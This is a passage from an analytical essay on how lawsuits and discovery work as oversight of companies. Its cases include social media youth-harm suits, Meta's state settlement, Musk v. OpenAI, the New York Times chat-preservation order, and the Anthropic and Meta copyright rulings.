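Polinsky and Shavell, two of the economists behind the model, doubt that lawsuits over widely sold products do enough good to justify the expense. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) argues that safety regulations and the fear of losing customers already give manufacturers strong reasons to be careful. It concludes that liability adds only modest benefits, while legal costs come to about a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. Polinsky and Shavell reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood whooping cough vaccine, and found no good evidence that liability had made any of them safer.

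The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this evidence was far too thin for such a sweeping conclusion. They also had less confidence in markets and regulators. Customers cannot avoid a danger they don't know about, and a lawsuit may be how they learn of it. Regulators can be slow, underfunded or too close to the industry. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that injured people are entitled to hold the responsible company to account, whether or not this makes anyone else safer. This is a serious argument about justice, but it does not bear on whether suits work as oversight.

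Polinsky and Shavell's case is weaker for AI because of the products they chose. Federal agencies certify aircraft, set standards for cars and license vaccines, so the three examples mostly show how little lawsuits add to strong regulation. In the United States, a company does not need a license from any comparable agency to release a chatbot. Polinsky and Shavell's estimate of legal costs is harder to dismiss, because product suits against AI developers will also be expensive, and much of the money will go to lawyers and expert witnesses.

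### Young people and social media

Thousands of families and school districts have sued Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, claiming that the companies designed their platforms to be addictive and damaged children's mental health. State governments have brought similar cases. A 1996 federal law protects the companies from liability for what their users post, so the private plaintiffs focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click.

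The first private case to reach a jury concerned a 20-year-old woman, Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for $2.1 million of the punitive damages, according to *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (Mealey's, 2026). TikTok and Snap had already settled for undisclosed sums. The judge refused to order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026).

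By early November no other private case in this litigation had produced a verdict. The next two teenagers whose cases came up for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two more teenagers, began on October 28, and Meta settled with the last of them two days later. Snap, the only defendant left, had settled by November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

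These were test cases, which courts try first so that both sides can judge what the other claims are worth. Each settlement leaves them with one fewer verdict to judge by.

The suits revealed a good deal before they settled. In October 2025 the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to show several internal documents in open court for the first time, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025). Soon afterwards, a 5,807-page filing became public in the parallel federal litigation. It included reports by four experts on the companies' research and staff messages. Politico's *Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms to drugs* quotes a Meta researcher calling Instagram "a drug."

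At Kaley's trial, jurors heard about Project Myst, a Meta survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents. According to Fortune (2026), her lawyer told jurors the survey showed that children who had experienced trauma or stress were especially vulnerable, and that parental controls made little difference. Such evidence gave parents and regulators facts about the products that they could not have gathered themselves, though it is not a balanced picture of what the companies knew, because lawyers select it to win.

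A state lawsuit won much more. A day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). The state did not have to wait for an injured child to find a lawyer, because its investigators could gather evidence themselves. They posed as children online and recorded both the sexual solicitations they received and Meta's response, as San Mateo Daily Journal's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* describes.

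Another trial against Meta opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went first with consumer protection claims, and 29 states joined in accusing the company of illegally collecting children's data. Bansal (2026), in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California*, expected the trial to last six to eight weeks, but Meta settled after eight days. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas in a separate deal, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the main agreement the same day.

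The product changes Meta must make matter more for oversight than the money, which it will pay over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has received, and answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

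If Project Myst's findings about parental controls are correct, it is reassuring that the time limits apply unless a parent removes them, so parents don't have to find a setting and switch it on. The daily limit will drop to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. This condition reduces the risk that Meta loses teenagers to its competitors. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same protections. A family suing over one child would have had little chance of negotiating terms for an industry.

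The states do not deserve all the credit. Private suits had been accumulating since 2022, a year before the states filed theirs, and both sets of cases were part of the same federal proceeding. Kaley's verdict was small, but 3,000 verdicts of that size would cost as much as Meta's $18 billion in settlements, and thousands of suits were waiting. Those suits are still pending because the settlement with the states does not directly affect them, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes. Outsiders cannot tell how much this threat influenced Meta. The private plaintiffs visibly achieved one verdict, now on appeal, some confidential settlements and a large body of public evidence, while the states obtained the audits and the limits on use.

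### How the record compares with the model

Fraud on the government fits the economic model well. A company can avoid liability at little cost by sending honest bills, but it has little other reason to do so, because federal officials who don't notice the fraud won't take their program's business elsewhere. Triple damages also roughly follow the rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. They would be the right size if the government caught one fraud in three, although nobody knows the true rate.

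Patent suits fail under the conditions the model predicts. Defendants have no cheap way to avoid them, courts struggle to tell infringement from innocent work, and a company's chance of being sued depends more on how much cash it has than on how it behaves. DuPont was in much the same position. It could not redesign Vitek's implant, and it had to pay legal bills even when it won, so its only effective precaution was to stop selling.

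The implant case also shows that Shavell's comparison leaves out the value of products that never reach anyone because a supplier has withdrawn. That loss can be larger than all the legal fees, and it is easy to overlook because patients who go without a new implant don't know whom to blame and have nobody to sue.

Shavell's suggestion that firms which hurt their customers will lose them anyway may not apply to social media. If the plaintiffs are right, the harm consists of customers finding it hard to leave, so the most harmful design may also be the most profitable. Lawsuits would then be more useful than they are for an unsafe toaster, which customers can easily stop buying. But it is difficult to prove that an app, rather than something else in a teenager's life, caused their depression. This difficulty made the first cases expensive to prepare, and it is one reason for trying a few before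 the rest.

Public enforcers also contributed more to the successes than the model suggests. Rosenberg and Sullivan add public and private penalties together, but in fraud cases public and private enforcers do different jobs. Insiders supply the facts, and the Justice Department supplies lawyers and some judgment about which suits deserve them. In the social media cases, families made the companies' internal research public, while the states obtained enforceable changes. Malpractice is the main example of private suits improving safety largely on their own, and the evidence for it is mixed.

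Even the best of these systems covers problems unevenly. Health care produced $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered under the False Claims Act in 2025, because the federal government spends heavily on it and insiders can expect a large reward. A fraud that costs taxpayers little but endangers many people would attract far less interest from whistleblowers and their lawyers.

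## How a lawsuit brings internal facts into the open

Meta's research on teenagers became public because the plaintiffs' lawyers could demand it and then use it in court. Few outsiders have this power over a company, and in many countries plaintiffs don't have it either. *Discovery as Regulation* (Zambrano 2020) contrasts the American system with that of civil law countries such as France and Germany, where judges supervise the gathering of evidence and keep it narrow, and the parties can't take depositions.

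Even in the United States, usually only the opposing lawyers see a document that a company hands over. It has to pass through several more stages before anyone else can read it, and at each stage somebody has a reason to stop it.

### From company files to the public record

A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep material that may be relevant, including emails and chat messages it would otherwise delete. Plaintiffs want this duty to start early and cover a lot, while the company would rather keep less to save money and avoid embarrassment over old messages. If the company loses electronic records it had to keep, a federal judge can order it to make up for the loss. The harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume the records were unfavorable, require a finding that the company meant to keep them from the other side. A company that deletes its messages every month, long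 before anyone threatens to sue, usually breaks no discovery rule.

The plaintiff next asks for documents by category, such as all messages about the decision to release a particular model. The federal rules require the material to be relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case. The plaintiff's lawyers don't know what exists, so they word the request broadly, and the company's lawyers read it narrowly. Confidential legal advice is privileged, which gives a company some reason to have its lawyers lead sensitive discussions about safety, although it can't make a fact secret by telling a lawyer. When the two sides disagree, judges often expect the company to show that the material is irrelevant. Appeals courts give trial judges little guidance on such rulings, and *Discovery Dark Matter* collects examples of the resulting errors.

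Parties usually exchange sensitive documents under a protective order, which limits who may see them. A judge is supposed to have good cause for such an order, and in an ordinary case considers each document separately. In large cases the two sides often agree at the outset on an "umbrella" order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential. The company wants this to protect trade secrets and avoid bad publicity. The plaintiff's lawyer might gain from publicity but also wants the documents soon, and arguing over each one could take months. Nobody in this negotiation represents the public. Zambrano cites some evidence that judges grant protective orders too often. Many parties also agree to delete the documents they received once the case ends.

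A document enters the court record only when someone uses it, typically by attaching it to a motion or showing it to a jury. A plaintiff trying to avoid summary judgment has good reason to attach the most damaging emails, and the company then asks the judge to seal them. The company must make a stronger case for secrecy than it did before the emails were filed, because the public has a presumptive right to see court proceedings and records. Federal courts in the western states, where many of the suits against AI developers are pending, require "compelling reasons" for sealing documents that bear on the merits. An email that has been confidential for a year can therefore become public soon after a lawyer files it with a brief.

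Sometimes neither side wants a document unsealed. Reporters and advocacy groups can intervene in the case and ask the judge to unseal it, but they have to know it exists and pay a lawyer to argue for its release. Lawyers and journalists have occasionally ignored protective orders and leaked documents.

Once the documents are public, other people can use them for purposes the first plaintiff never considered. In the 1990s Minnesota sued the tobacco companies and opened a depository of more than 35 million pages from its case, which private plaintiffs then used to build their own suits. Later suits should also cost less, since a company that has already searched its files doesn't need to search them again. In litigation over Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, the plaintiffs' lawyers published hundreds of company emails, partly to pressure the company to settle.

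Claims Journal describes a Reuters survey in which 17 federal departments and agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, could not point to an explicit policy on obtaining court evidence relevant to their work. A lawyer who defends companies told Reuters that this hardly matters: "The protective order cannot block the government." An agency can subpoena documents that a protective order keeps from the public, but it first has to learn that they exist. The company knows about them but has no wish to tell the agency, and opposing lawyers know too, but the order may prevent them from telling it.

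### Discovery as a form of regulation

Lawyers usually justify discovery as a way to reach accurate verdicts and fair settlements. Zambrano argues that it also works as regulation. Agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. When Congress relies mainly on private plaintiffs to enforce a law, they need similar powers, and discovery provides those powers. In both agency investigations and private lawsuits, the company generally pays to find and produce the documents.

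If discovery replaces an agency's investigation, a judge deciding whether discovery costs too much should compare it with that investigation, not only with the money at stake. Agency investigations can be very demanding. In one labor case, a court enforced subpoenas against McDonald's over the company's objection that it would have to produce 160,000 pages at a cost of more than $1 million, while its liability could not exceed $50,000.

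Zambrano's best example is a suit in which the defendants won. Disney's shareholders claimed that the company had improperly awarded $140 million to a departing executive. Discovery produced more than 9,000 pages of business records, private correspondence and testimony, but the court found no liability. Disney and several of its competitors still changed how their boards worked because of what the documents revealed, other companies' lawyers used the case to persuade their clients to do the same, and the evidence informed new federal rules. In a much smaller case, a lifeguard sued the city of Boca Raton over sexual harassment. The suit showed in detail how the city had failed to tell employees about its harassment policy, and employers across the country then rewrote theirs.

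Zambrano acknowledges that these examples are favorable to his argument. The companies may have changed their practices because lawsuits are expensive and embarrassing, regardless of what the documents contained. He does not claim that courts currently allow the right amount of discovery. His argument applies best to laws that Congress deliberately left to private plaintiffs to enforce. It applies less well to injury suits, which rest mostly on judge-made state law, though he expects discovery to have similar effects there.

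An agency can demand documents before it accuses anyone, even out of what one court called "official curiosity." A private plaintiff normally has to file a complaint first, and the complaint has to describe a plausible violation, which is difficult when the proof is inside the company. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a trade secret suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had already rewritten its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. The plausibility requirement spares companies from groundless searches, but it also protects companies that hide their conduct well.

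Many private plaintiffs, like whistleblowers in fraud cases, know the business well enough to ask for the right documents, which gives them an advantage over an agency.

*When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) argues that a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make a product safer when manufacturers conceal what they know, contrary to the common view that regulators are better than courts at keeping products safe. Regulators may know little because, according to *Commons Ignorance* (Wagner, 2004), the law requires companies to report on specified activities, and outside these the makers of hazardous products "remain essentially invisible to regulators." A plaintiff's lawyer who will be paid only for winning has a strong reason to look further. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that evidence from injury suits can also prompt new safety rules.

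The federal agencies responsible for car safety and consumer products have fined at least 90 companies for reporting failures since 2009, according to Claims Journal. The fines support Wagner's view that companies withhold safety information, but they also show that regulators catch some of these companies without a lawsuit.

Wagner's examples include the suits over silicone breast implants, which only partly support the case for discovery. The plaintiffs blamed the implants for diseases throughout the body, but in 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific advisory body, found no good evidence for this. Internal documents can prove that a company skipped tests or hid bad results, but not that its product made people ill, and jurors who have read an incriminating email may confuse the two.

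### What companies learn about themselves

A company's leaders may also not know what its files contain. Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, describes lawsuits as "unsolicited audits by deeply dissatisfied customers" and gives the example of an ignition switch that General Motors began putting in its Chevrolet Cobalt in 2002. The switch could cut the engine while the car was moving. In 2006 a company engineer approved a better version but reportedly told nobody, and the new part kept the old part's number. Investigators at General Motors could not work out why newer Cobalts didn't stall.

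In 2011 the parents of Brooke Melton, who had died in a 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt, sued General Motors and hired an engineer, Mark Hood. Hood took apart the ignition switch from her car, compared it with a new one from a dealer, and found that they were different. His discovery led to a recall of 2.6 million vehicles. By then the faulty switch had contributed to more than a dozen deaths, so the lawsuit came far too late for many of the victims. But it gave Hood a reason to compare the switches, and no earlier investigation had found the problem.

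Organizations differ a good deal in how much they learn from being sued. Schwartz studied 26 law enforcement agencies, interviewed 35 people about hospitals' practices, and surveyed more than 400 hospital staff responsible for risk and patient safety. Fewer than 5% of those surveyed said they rarely or never used information from lawsuits to improve care. One hospital noticed a cluster of suits over blood clots in the lungs and made changes that its risk manager called "hugely effective." Most police departments, by contrast, made little effort to record what the suits against them alleged or revealed. One of the few that did learned that officers on the night shift at a single station were often striking people on the head. Retraining and closer supervision reduced both the blows and the lawsuits.

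Hospitals had the staff to study lawsuits and considered them a useful source of information, while most police departments lacked the staff and didn't consider lawsuits useful. Manufacturers may be more like police departments. Schwartz cites an older study by George Eads and Peter Reuter in which companies regarded product suits as more or less random, and the two with the most suits took steps to keep litigation from influencing their designs. An AI developer could do the same by leaving every lawsuit to its legal department.

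Even an attentive organization gets a distorted picture from lawsuits. Few injured people sue, the amount they recover depends more on how badly they were hurt than on how badly the defendant behaved, and the evidence may be years old by the time the case ends. The delay matters particularly for AI developers, which often replace a model within months. Airlines can learn about near misses better through the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting system, which collects thousands of reports of them. Lawsuits still reveal some incidents that airlines don't have to report, such as injuries from turbulence.

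Critics also worry that the threat of discovery makes employees stop writing things down. A company that estimates how many people its product might hurt, and then sells it anyway, may have made a lawful decision that will look terrible in court. The safest course for its lawyers is to discourage the estimate. Evidence on this is thin, but Schwartz's research on hospitals suggests that lawsuits do not necessarily prevent frank discussion of mistakes. A protective order may help, since managers may investigate more thoroughly if they expect the results to stay private, but other companies then learn nothing from the investigation.

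### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had given the money for. He was an unusual private plaintiff because he had once been an insider, could afford any lawyer, and stood to gain as a competitor if the case damaged OpenAI.

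The trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI lasted three weeks. Senior people at OpenAI testified, and lawyers showed the jury internal messages. In May 2026 the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that it ended a claim for $150 billion.

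Some of the most revealing evidence came out before the trial began. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025 about the board's brief removal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying." Most of the evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, so the memo was partly secondhand. Sutskever also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic in the days after they fired Altman.

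Other documents concerned OpenAI's early plans to make money. Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote in private notes in 2017 that it would be a lie to claim commitment to the nonprofit and then adopt a for-profit form three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes selectively. The judge cited the notes in January 2026 when she refused to end the case before trial.

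The outline of this story was already public. The board had said in 2023 that Altman was not "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said publicly the next year that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Journalists had reported on Sutskever's complaints and on the approach to Anthropic. OpenAI had published emails from its early years to show that Musk had once supported a for-profit structure. Discovery added testimony under oath, the text of documents that outsiders had known only from anonymous sources, and Brockman's notes, which outsiders had not known about.

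The evidence covered governance much more than safety. A board that can't trust what the chief executive tells it will have trouble overseeing safety, so the testimony about Altman is relevant to both. But Musk's claim was about promises made to a donor, so his lawyers had little reason to ask how well OpenAI tests its current models or how often those tests fail.

Reporters used the documents first, writing about the deposition and the notes months before the trial. The documents were less useful to the officials with the most direct authority over OpenAI's structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They had agreed to the terms of its reorganization in October 2025, before most of the evidence was public. They could have investigated without waiting for Musk's lawsuit, and they can still use the trial record if they revisit the agreement.

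An appeal would first have to address whether Musk sued in time. Even if he won on that point, he would need further proceedings to get a ruling on what OpenAI had promised. The verdict therefore gives other developers almost no guidance about what they owe their donors. But they now have reason to expect that a well-funded rival can get their private notes read out in court, which may lead executives to behave better or just to keep fewer notes.

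### Users' chats in the New York Times case

The studies that Zambrano reviews suggest that discovery costs very little in most federal cases, although cost is companies' main complaint about it. More than half of civil cases involve little or no discovery, and where there is some, the median defendant spends the equivalent of 3.3% of the sum in dispute. Fewer than 5% of cases have high discovery costs, but these tend to be complex, and the major suits against AI developers are probably among them. Most of the studies rely on surveys of lawyers or judges. In *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse*, Lahav (2018) complains that people fill the gaps in this evidence with a few memorable examples, and that critics of discovery rarely consider its benefits to the public.

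Discovery can also burden people outside the case, as it did ChatGPT's users in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training, and it wanted users' chats as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced the articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output data that it would otherwise delete. This included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts but not the versions sold to large businesses and universities.

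OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users. Some users tried to join the case to protest, but the judge denied their requests. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The parties later agreed to end it, and OpenAI no longer had to save new chats after September 26, although it had to keep what it had already saved.

The parties then disputed which chats OpenAI had to hand over. News organizations had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of a 20 million chat sample. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant to the case. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She reasoned that chats containing no news articles could still bear on OpenAI's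 fair use defense. It is also hard to estimate how often ChatGPT copies articles if the sample leaves out chats in which it doesn't.

She denied OpenAI's request to reconsider, and Judge Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. Both judges relied on the protective order and the removal of names and other identifying details. Judge Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had voluntarily given the chats to OpenAI.

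The safeguards greatly reduce the risk to any one user but don't remove it. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers, and someone who knows them might recognize the story without a name. The users didn't choose the lawsuit or the lawyers, and a person who deletes a conversation reasonably expects it to be gone. The newspaper did need evidence, and 20 million chats are a small share of the total. But the loss of privacy fell on the users, so neither side had to take it into account when deciding how hard to fight.

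The public is also unlikely to learn much from the sample. The plaintiffs' experts have the 20 million conversations to study copying, and the protective order keeps them from sharing the data with anyone investigating a different problem, such as a researcher who could use it to estimate how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a delusion.

### Where disclosure stops

Plaintiffs may ask only about matters relevant to their claims. Discovery in copyright suits has produced documents about pirated books, but it would not normally reach a developer's safety tests. Courts also hold plaintiffs to the theory they began with. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by anonymous programmers who accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking their source code. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers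 had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue a theory about the material fed into AI systems.

Lawyers sometimes come across a document that reveals a serious problem they weren't looking for. They may be unable to act on it, because the protective order forbids them to publish the document and the judge will not hear arguments about an unrelated danger. They could ask the judge for permission to alert a regulator, but they owe their effort to the client, who may not benefit.

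A settlement can stop disclosure at any stage. Scheduled depositions don't take place, and unfiled documents stay confidential or go back to the company. A company is likely to pay the most for silence just before a jury would see a damaging document.

Even a defendant in the same case may not learn what another defendant agreed to. Musk's companies had sued both Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, which they said violated antitrust law. In September 2026 his AI business, by then called SpaceXAI, settled with Apple but kept its claims against OpenAI. OpenAI filed an emergency motion to see the terms, arguing that they might undermine the case against it (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The judge also wanted to know why Musk was dropping the claims against Apple alone (AppleInsider, *Musk doesn't get to just walk away from his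 Apple lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI could ask for the terms because it was still defending itself in the case. If Musk had settled with both companies, nobody left in the case would have had a reason to request them.

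## Copyright suits against AI developers

Authors, news outlets and other copyright owners have filed dozens of suits against AI developers. A suit by authors against Anthropic led to the largest known US copyright settlement, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

Copyright suits attract lawyers who work for a share of the recovery. Ownership is usually easy to prove, because courts presume a registration certificate is valid if the owner registered within five years of publication. An owner who registered in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work, with the top of the range reserved for willful infringement. A developer that downloads a million books has treated every owner in much the same way, so one class action can cover them all. Some owners, such as large newspapers, hold so many works that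 they can afford to sue without a contingency lawyer.

### What Anthropic did with the books

Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's book collection comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021, just after the company was founded, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 books that he knew were pirated. Anthropic later downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Both are shadow libraries, websites that give books away regardless of copyright. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid what he called a "legal/practice/business slog."

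Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licenses and then let the conversations lapse. His team bought millions of print books instead, many of them used. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

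Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. Anthropic relied on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on its market. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup considered training, scanning and piracy separately, and ruled differently on piracy than on the other two.

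To train its models, Anthropic copied each book it selected, removed page numbers and other clutter, and converted the text into numbers that a model can process. Alsup accepted, for the sake of argument, that the finished model had memorized the books almost word for word. He still found the training to be fair use, because its purpose was very different from that of a book and the authors did not claim that Claude had ever given a user a copy of their work. The authors also argued that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well also creates competition for authors, and that copyright law does not protect them from it.

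The scanning was fair use because Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones and had not passed them on. The pirated library was not fair use, because Anthropic had planned to keep the books indefinitely, including those it would never train on, and could have bought them. Buying a copy later did not excuse the earlier theft, although it might reduce the damages. Alsup ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

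A developer can follow this ruling cheaply, but it offers authors very little for the future. A company can lawfully train on secondhand copies of their books, and authors receive nothing from secondhand sales.

### The settlement and the people outside it

Alsup allowed the case over the pirated books to proceed as a class action, and Anthropic asked an appeals court to review that decision. The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, before the appeals court had ruled, so the trial never took place. Anthropic had good reason to settle, because damages of $150,000 for each of the 482,460 works now in the settlement would have cost it $72 billion. At the $750 minimum, damages would have been $362 million.

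Some authors objected that $3,000 a book was too little when the law allows fifty times as much. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, replied that a jury might have awarded nothing, and that a verdict of many billions would also have been risky. Courts have warned that very large totals of statutory damages may violate the defendant's right to due process, so the authors might have won at trial and then spent years defending the award on appeal.

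By April 2026, class members had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Their lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20% of the fund, then reduced the request to $187.5 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the reduced request and awarded them about $101.6 million, 3.75 times the value of their hours at normal rates. The court is withholding a tenth of the award until the lawyers account for how the fund was paid out to the class.

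Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms that worked on the case but received no share of the fee have appealed. Separate appeals against the settlement's approval did not stop the first payments. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, scheduled them for the week of November 23, 2026, and *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that authors have begun to receive them. The first installment is $2,203.56 a work, about 70% of the total. Anthropic's last $450 million became due within 30 days of its stock market listing on November 19.

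Many authors will keep only half of the award. Penguin Random House tells its authors that the default is an equal split with the publisher. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, expects about $21 million. Writer Beware quotes writers who are angry about the split. The split does not affect deterrence, since Anthropic pays the same either way.

The class excludes many books that Anthropic pirated. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and its owner had to have registered its copyright within five years of publication. The registration also had to come before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication. Books that Anthropic took only from Books3 do not qualify. The company downloaded more than seven million copies, but the class list has fewer than half a million works. Duplicates and missing registrations each explain some of the gap. Anthropic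 had five copies of one Bartz novel, for example. Several Italian publishers asked the judge to add works to the list, but she refused.

The owners of these books keep their right to sue. But without a timely registration they generally can't claim statutory damages, and they have to prove an actual loss that may be no more than the price of one copy. Few lawyers would take such a case. Coverage under the settlement therefore depends on registration, although Anthropic treated registered and unregistered books alike.

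The release is narrow, which is better for oversight than a broad one. Class members gave up claims over Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to August 25, 2025, but they can still sue over anything it does later and over text that Claude produces. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) contrasts this with a proposed settlement over Google's book scanning, which a court rejected in 2011 partly because it would have released future claims. In November 2026 another group of authors sued Anthropic and five other AI companies over the same pirate libraries, according to Faisal.

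### Whether $3,000 a book deters piracy

If buying and scanning a used book costs $15, the $3,000 award is 200 times the cost of obeying the law. Under the economists' rule for harms that often go unpunished, and with the harm counted as one lost sale, this is the right amount for a company that expects to pay for one in 200 of the books it pirates.

That comparison makes the settlement look larger than it was, because Anthropic did not pay for most of the copies it took. Spread over seven million copies, $1.5 billion is about $214 each, or 14 times the lawful price. Buying all seven million would have cost $105 million. On these figures, a company would expect piracy to save money only if it thought its chance of paying such a settlement was below 7%. Dozens of suits are pending and the methods of discovery are well known, so a developer that starts downloading pirated books today could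 hardly count on a chance that low.

Anthropic probably downloaded the books in 2021 more to save time than money. It was a new company in a hurry, and downloading was much faster than buying and scanning. The settlement was large relative to the revenue of over $1 billion a year mentioned in Alsup's ruling, but it is much smaller relative to the company's $81.3 billion stock offering, the figure in Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026). If quick access to books was responsible for even 2% of that sum, the piracy paid for itself, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it was. Anthropic stated in the settlement that it had not trained any commercially released model on any part of the two larger libraries. Alsup found that it had used parts of them to train other models.

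The threat of a suit influenced Anthropic before the authors filed one in August 2024. By the middle of that year, it was buying print books. But it did not agree to delete the pirated files until the settlement, which requires Anthropic to destroy them once it no longer has a legal duty to preserve them.

It is harder to say whether the public got good value. The plaintiffs' lawyers have spent, or expect to spend, time worth about $27 million at their normal rates. The expenses of the case and of distributing the money should add roughly $21 million, not counting Anthropic's own legal fees. That is a lot to spend on making a company buy secondhand books, since authors earn nothing from those sales. The better argument for the suit is that if piracy were lawful for anyone who planned a worthwhile use of a book, few people would need to pay for books. Anthropic conceded that such a rule would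 destroy the publishing market.

### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, also of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled against thirteen authors who had sued Meta, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman. Chhabria explained in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that the authors lost because they "made the wrong arguments," but he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in most cases.

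The authors suing Meta made two arguments. The first was that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their books. Meta had trained the models not to do this, and its expert used prompts designed to extract memorized text and got no more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The second was that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing their books as training data. Judge Chhabria held that authors have no right to those fees. The argument is circular, since Meta would owe the fees only if training required permission.

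He thought plaintiffs could win by arguing market dilution, the idea that a model trained on novels or biographies will produce so many similar works that the originals sell less. He took this argument far more seriously than Alsup had, reasoning that teaching a class of children to write does not let one person turn out countless books, as a language model does. Well-known authors might be safe, but a typical romance or spy novelist might not be. The thirteen authors had barely mentioned the argument and offered no evidence for it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Fair Use Loss to Meta Shows Copyright Plaintiffs How to Win* (2025) called the ruling a roadmap for future plaintiffs.

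The two judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a separate act that needed its own justification. Chhabria judged the downloads by their ultimate purpose, training, and considered them part of the same fair use. Under Chhabria's approach, the claim that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion would have been much weaker. Neither ruling binds the other judge, and because the Anthropic case settled, no appeals court will use it to resolve the disagreement.

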